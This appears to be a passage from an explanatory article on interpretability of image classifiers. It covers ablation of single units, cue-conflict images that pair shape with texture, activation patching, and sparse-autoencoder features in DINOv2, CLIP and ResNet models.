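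### Why a response does not show a causal role

A unit can pass all of these tests without affecting the label. If a cat-fur unit in a ResNet-50's second-to-last layer has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.01 in the score for "tabby cat", it adds only 0.1 to that score. When "tabby cat" leads the next category by 2, removing the unit doesn't change the label. Removing a unit with a larger weight may not change it either if many other units also respond to cat fur.

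Researchers test a unit's influence by removing it, for example by setting its activation to zero for every image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that how selectively a unit responded to a category was a poor guide to how much removing it reduced the network's overall accuracy.

Overall accuracy, however, is an insensitive measure of what one unit does. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) also found that removing a single unit hardly affected overall accuracy, and that selectivity predicted this small loss poorly. But removing a unit could considerably reduce accuracy on particular categories, and selectivity predicted these losses well. Removing a cat-fur unit could therefore greatly reduce accuracy on a few breeds of cat while barely changing the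 average over 1,000 categories.

The four kinds of image allow a more specific test. The researcher records the network's score for "cat" on each kind, removes the unit and records the scores again. If the unit conveys evidence of cat fur, removing it should lower the "cat" score more on elephants with cat fur than on cats with elephant skin. If the score falls equally on both, the removal may simply have damaged the network. Removing other units with similar average activations shows how large a drop to expect from damage alone. Islam and colleagues removed units but did not run such a test.

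Setting a unit to zero can put the network in an unusual state if the unit is almost never inactive on ordinary images. It is often better to replace the unit's activation with its average over many images, or with its activation on another image. For example, a researcher could run the network on an image of a cat with elephant skin, but substitute the unit's activation on the same cat with cat fur. If the score for "cat" rises, changing that unit's activation is sufficient to change the score under those conditions. This still doesn't show that the network normally depends on the unit, because other units may supply the same evidence.

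### Sparse-autoencoder features

Because units often mix features, many researchers now study the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to re-express a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given image. In the simplest version, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) describe in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, the list $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the original activations $x$ are

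$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large or numerous nonzero values in $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and a higher λ leaves fewer features active. A researcher can run the four-image test on a feature exactly as on a unit.

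Olson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet. They looked for features that are active for a whole group of related ImageNet categories, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships, and for nothing else. With the strictest threshold, they found 479 such features among the 491,520 that the autoencoders learned across all layers of DINOv2, and none among the network's own 61,440 units.

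The question about "cat fur" also applies to a name like "whale". One of these features responds to both orcas and grey whales, whose skins have quite different patterns, so it probably isn't responding to a particular skin pattern. But both animals have smooth bodies, and photographs usually show them in the sea. Images that combine whale and elephant shapes with whale and elephant textures, on a plain background, would help show whether the feature responds to the outline, the skin or the water.

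Olson and colleagues examined shape and texture only with sketches, by training a classifier on all the features together. When the classifier used the features instead of the original activations, its accuracy on sketches rose from 62.2% to 63.4% for DINOv2 and fell from 28.8% to 25.4% for the ResNet. These figures measure how useful the whole set of features is, and a sketch has no texture to conflict with its shape, so this was not a cue-conflict test of single features.

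There seems to be little work that applies cue-conflict images to individual units or sparse-autoencoder features. The nearest recent example, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), uses them to test subspaces, which are sets of directions in a network's activations that combine many units. One subspace is supposed to contain an image's content and the other its style. For each conflict image, the researchers found the most similar images within each subspace. These tended to share the conflict image's shape category in the content subspace and its texture category in the style subspace. But the paper also reports a high texture match in both subspaces, so the content subspace still contains a good deal of texture and the two are not cleanly separated.

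*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closest to a test of causal role. It trains sparse autoencoders on the activations of individual patches in a vision transformer and treats the description of each feature as a hypothesis to test by experiment. In this view, an explanation should make sense to people, be testable under controlled conditions and allow precise changes to the model's behaviour. The autoencoder makes such changes possible because a researcher can raise or lower one entry of $z$, convert $z$ back into activations and run the rest of the network on them.

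To test a feature described as "cat fur", the researcher would lower its value for an image of an elephant with cat fur and check whether the score for "cat" falls, then do the same for a cat with elephant skin. Before doing this, the researcher would need to compare the autoencoder's reconstruction error across the four kinds of image. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs may reconstruct conflict images poorly, and a feature could then be inactive because the autoencoder failed, even though the network's activations still contain the information.
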